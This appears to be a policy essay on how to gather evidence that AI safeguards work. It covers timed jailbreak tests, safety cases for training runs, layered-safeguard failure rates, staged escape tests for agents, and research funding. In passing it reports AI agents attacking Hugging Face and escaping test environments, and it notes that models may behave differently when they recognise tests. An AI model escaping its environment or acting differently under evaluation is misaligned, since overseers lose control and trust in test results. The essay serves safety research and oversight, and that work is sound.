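In published results, AISI's expert needed about seven hours to jailbreak a leading system for biological misuse. If seven hours were the average and novices searched as well as the expert, 94% of novices would succeed within 20 hours, and the classifier would achieve almost nothing. The provider would have to run a separate test to show that novices are much slower than experts, which is likely. It would also need a separate case for skilled groups, because this one covers only novices.

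Setting out the argument like this lets critics dispute a particular number. Someone who expects 1,000 attempts a year can calculate that the model would add 0.09 attacks even with the classifier, and the provider has to answer that objection.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for this requirement, since the models responsible were not on the market.

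In this situation the model itself is the possible attacker, and it changes during training, so evidence from the first week may not hold in the sixth. A large number of runs can also be misleading if the runs aren't independent. When 20,000 agents leave notes for one another, for example, one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. Clymer and colleagues' case depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use, which is one of the hardest assumptions to defend for a model in training.

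A developer could claim that staff would stop any agent within 30 minutes of its reaching an outside network. To test this, the developer could instruct agents to attempt an escape in a closed copy of the system and time how long staff take to stop them. An outside connection that went unnoticed for more than 30 minutes would disprove the claim.

Staff let OpenAI's cyber test continue after the alarm in June 2026. If OpenAI had written down beforehand which findings would invalidate a safety case for the test, they would have had to stop it or explain why the case still held.

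## What research would be needed

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, claims that there is no science of safe AI. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues accept that companies test their models, but criticise developers for fixing known faults one at a time, with no theory to predict the next one.

They argue, in part, that nobody knows how safe a general-purpose model should be or how to measure its safety. They borrow a scheme from car electronics that rates a hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how well the driver can control it. For advanced AI, they think the harm could be very large, but they find no sound way to estimate its likelihood and no standard measure of control.

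They also consider the usual techniques too weak. Training on human feedback suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, and tests cover only some of the ways a model could do harm. Interpretability researchers have trouble explaining a network's internal computations because a single unit may respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

Their spending comparison is less convincing. They say drug companies spend 45 times more on safety than AI companies do, but they get this by dividing a share of drug research spending (90%) by a share of published AI papers (2%). This calculation doesn't measure the real spending gap, though the gap is probably large.

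One study found that about half of the commonly used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer can therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

### How far recent work answers the claim

Janků and colleagues relied on evidence up to 2024. Since then, AISI has measured safeguards in hours of expert work, and FAR.AI has measured them in dollars. Hong and colleagues have run a randomised trial. Clymer and colleagues have shown how a safety case could use such results.

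Standards have improved less. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that these typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. They also conclude that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. "No science" is now too strong a description of research on the misuse of closed models, but it is still fair for research on manipulation and loss of control, and for estimating how much harm a test result implies.

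*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Sometimes researchers disagree about the method, such as how to keep a test valid as models improve. Sometimes AI practice doesn't fit established risk management, as when companies treat a measure of what a model can do as a measure of risk. In other cases people know roughly what to do but don't do it, so more research will help little. The review puts the shortage of independent assessors in this last group.

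They name who should work on each problem but deliberately propose no solutions. Six kinds of study would provide much of the missing evidence. The sample sizes and prices below are illustrative.

### Attacks with a fixed budget

The first study would measure what share of attackers with a given budget can defeat a safeguard. Most published tests can't measure this. According to Bengio and colleagues, red-teaming results can depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

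The organisers should publish the attackers' budget and the definition of success before testing starts. Suppose 60 people work separately, each with 20 hours and €500 of computing. If nobody succeeds, then by the rule of three the success rate for such attackers is probably below about 5%. If 12 succeed, the true rate is probably between 11% and 32%, so a provider that had claimed less than 10% would probably be wrong. At €100 an hour for the testers' time, the test would cost about €150,000, including computing.

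Well-funded groups are much harder to study. A team of ten experts working for three months counts as one trial, and if it fails, similar teams might still succeed up to 95% of the time. Nobody is likely to pay for 60 such teams. Researchers could instead measure how fast the success rate rises as they increase the time allowed from 20 hours to 200, though they would still have to extrapolate to well-funded groups.

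The same design works when the model is the attacker. The organisers would give agents a fixed amount of computing power, instruct them to escape from a closed copy of the developer's network, and let them share notes as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. This would test the controls, but not whether a model would attack them unprompted.

### Whether layers fail together

For layered safeguards, the important number is how often the second layer fails when the first has already failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied this on small, older models, and someone needs to repeat the work on a commercial product.

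The provider would record whether each layer caught each attack, even when another layer had already blocked it. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and account reviewers also miss 10%. If the reviewers miss 12% of the attacks that get past the classifier, 1.2% of all attacks get past both, and the layers are nearly independent. If they miss 60% of those attacks, 6% of all attacks get past both. To collect 100 attacks that get past the classifier, testers would need about 1,000 attempts. If the classifier missed only 0.5% of attacks, they would need about 20,000 and would have to automate most of the work.

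Attackers adapt to the safeguards they face, so the organisers should also assign new attackers at random to versions with different layers switched on, which makes eight versions if there are three layers. All the attackers should try the same requests, because some requests are easier than others whatever the safeguard.

Some shared weaknesses are easier to find by analysing a system's design than by testing it. Ziosi and colleagues describe fault trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace an accident back to its possible causes. A fault tree of OpenAI's test environment might have shown that the barriers around the agents and the barriers between them depended on the same package service. Testers could then deliberately break such a component and see what else stops working.

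### Trials with safeguards on and off

Adding a third group to Hong and colleagues' trial could make it a test of safeguards. This group would learn known jailbreaks and then use the same models with the classifiers on.

The result would suggest that the safeguards work if the group using models with safeguards did about as well as the group with only the internet, while the group using models without them did clearly better. If both groups with models did equally well, and better than the internet-only group, the safeguards would have failed.

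A trial that measured success at individual steps would need fewer people than one that counted only novices who completed the whole process. With about 185 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Hong and colleagues saw at the cell-growing step. But success at one step is weaker evidence about a complete attack.

Participants must also work on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and a real classifier may allow these substitutes. The provider would therefore have to train a copy of its classifier to block them. Researchers would need to check that the copy blocks them about as reliably as the original blocks dangerous requests.

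A cyber version could be cheaper, with novices attacking a closed practice network for a few days. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often neglect how much their models help people in this field.

### Test results compared with real use

A safeguard can pass its tests and still fail in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

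To find out which tests predict real failures, evaluators could publish a predicted failure rate for each subject before a model's release. Afterwards, reviewers would examine a random sample of conversations, including ones that no safeguard had flagged. They would need 300,000 conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. An AI model would have to do most of the reading, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

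Researchers could repeat this for a dozen models. If the models with better test scores also failed less often in use, and the predicted failure rates were within perhaps a factor of three of the real ones, regulators could put more trust in the tests. If the scores had no relation to the failures, even a careful test would be poor evidence of how the product behaves in use.

The sample should include agents working inside AI companies. The best internal systems are more capable than the public ones, according to Bengio and colleagues, and several of the 2026 incidents began in internal tests.

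Public incident data can't replace this study. Ziosi and colleagues point out that collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on voluntary reports and lack a common format. Researchers also need to know how often people use each model, since ten incidents in a thousand uses is far worse than ten in a billion.

### Durability after changes

For open-weight models, researchers need to know what resources it takes to restore a dangerous ability. OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning did not bring its two open-weight models up to its high-risk thresholds, but it ran that test itself.

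A more convincing study would give the weights to several outside teams, with budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours on one AI chip. The teams would choose their own training data and settings. The safeguard would do well if restoring the ability took about as many hours as teaching it to a model that had never had it, and badly if ten hours were enough. Researchers should also test the model with a search tool and after harmless changes, such as fine-tuning on medical notes.

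The most valuable version of this research would test whether filtering the training data still works in models larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers would train two 70-billion-parameter models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Training each on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 400,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the pair would cost about $1.6 million, which is very little for a leading AI company but more than most university groups could afford.

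### Proofs for narrow uses

According to Bengio and colleagues, current proofs assume that a system will operate in the conditions its developers tested, are untested against many kinds of adversary, and don't scale to large models. Researchers can avoid the scaling problem by proving properties of the software around a model, such as a sandbox or the program that approves an agent's commands to a power grid.

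Researchers would need to publish a proof that the system meets its safety specification, along with the proof's assumptions, and then pay attackers to try to break the working system. An attack that did harm without violating the specification would show that the specification was incomplete. If an assumption turned out to be false, the proof would not apply to the system.

Engineers also need to measure how often the assumptions fail. To show that the assumptions behind a grid controller fail less than once in a million decisions, an operator would need three million decisions without a failure. At one decision every five minutes, that means about 29 years of records from one site, or one year from 29 similar sites. The sites would have to be fairly independent, but a cold winter could affect all of them at once.

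### Access, money and secure facilities

Outside researchers can't do most of this work alone.

| Study | What outsiders lack | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget attacks | Permission to attack without losing their accounts, and an unguarded model for comparison | Providers, if necessary at the AI Office's demand |
| Failures of layers | Each layer's verdicts | Providers |
| Trials with safeguards on and off | Laboratories, unguarded models and money for hundreds of participants | National institutes, public funders and providers |
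| Tests compared with use | Conversations, internal logs and incident reports | Providers and the AI Office |
| Durability | Computing power and secure storage for dangerous data | Public computing centres and national institutes |
| Proofs | Operating data and engineers' time | Grid operators and research agencies |

The UK's AISI has experienced testers but depends largely on companies' cooperation. The AI Office can demand access to models and is building secure places to test them, but its evaluation unit is small. It could commission outside teams, and its Scientific Panel could approve the test designs and pass marks before the results are known.

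The Code of Practice already requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, note that this access includes the model's chain of thought. That would still not be enough for the study of layers or the comparison with real use, because both need the provider's records.

Giving testers deeper access to a model makes theft and leaks more likely. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. In principle, an isolated computer could run the model on the questions and release only the score. Ziosi and colleagues say that how to protect both sides remains largely unexplored.

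They also warn that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and could sometimes block publication. They discuss remedies including a shared fund, assessors whom a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Janků and colleagues suggest requiring developers to set aside substantial resources for safety research, and those resources could pay for the fund.

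### Programmes under way

ARIA's £22 million for proofs about software and hardware comes closest to funding one of these studies. LawZero's C$300 million is mainly for building a new kind of safeguard, and AISI's grants of up to £4 million are for protecting society from AI's effects. All three are worthwhile, but none is mainly for testing the safeguards that companies use now.

The EU has announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is meant to create a European AI research council. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could make work on reliable and safe AI more scientifically rigorous if the EU designs it well. RAISE would be well suited to fund the durability study, whose results would help every developer that publishes weights.

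New laws may also lead to better data. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Ziosi and colleagues maintain an online list of open problems so that research groups can avoid duplicating work.

### Can studies keep up with the models?

A serious objection to this programme is that models change faster than researchers can study them. Developers had already released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial.

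Researchers can save time by keeping a study running and replacing the models in it, much as platform trials in medicine add new drugs as they become available. The laboratory, ethics approval and trained staff would stay in place. Each round should include one older model, so that researchers can tell whether a change in results comes from the new model or from different participants.

Researchers can use quick tests between rounds of the slow trials if they check the tests against the trial results. Suppose a two-day written test had correctly predicted which of five earlier models helped novices in the laboratory. Researchers could then reasonably use it to assess the sixth model while the next trial was under way, though its prediction might be wrong.

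Testers can also allow for improvements that are likely to come soon. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluations often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it may have later. A test that provides more of these resources would stay relevant for longer. The test report should name the changes that would make the result out of date, such as a new search tool or a large rise in capability.

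Some findings should stay valid longer than others. A proof about a sandbox still holds when a stronger model runs inside it, if the sandbox's software and the proof's assumptions haven't changed. Tests of a model's own behaviour are likely to become outdated soonest, because newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

If a study still can't finish in time, the developer can wait. The Code of Practice already requires signatories not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, and missing evidence is a good reason for a larger safety margin. Waiting is expensive for a company whose competitors carry on, so the AI Office would have to ask all of them to wait.
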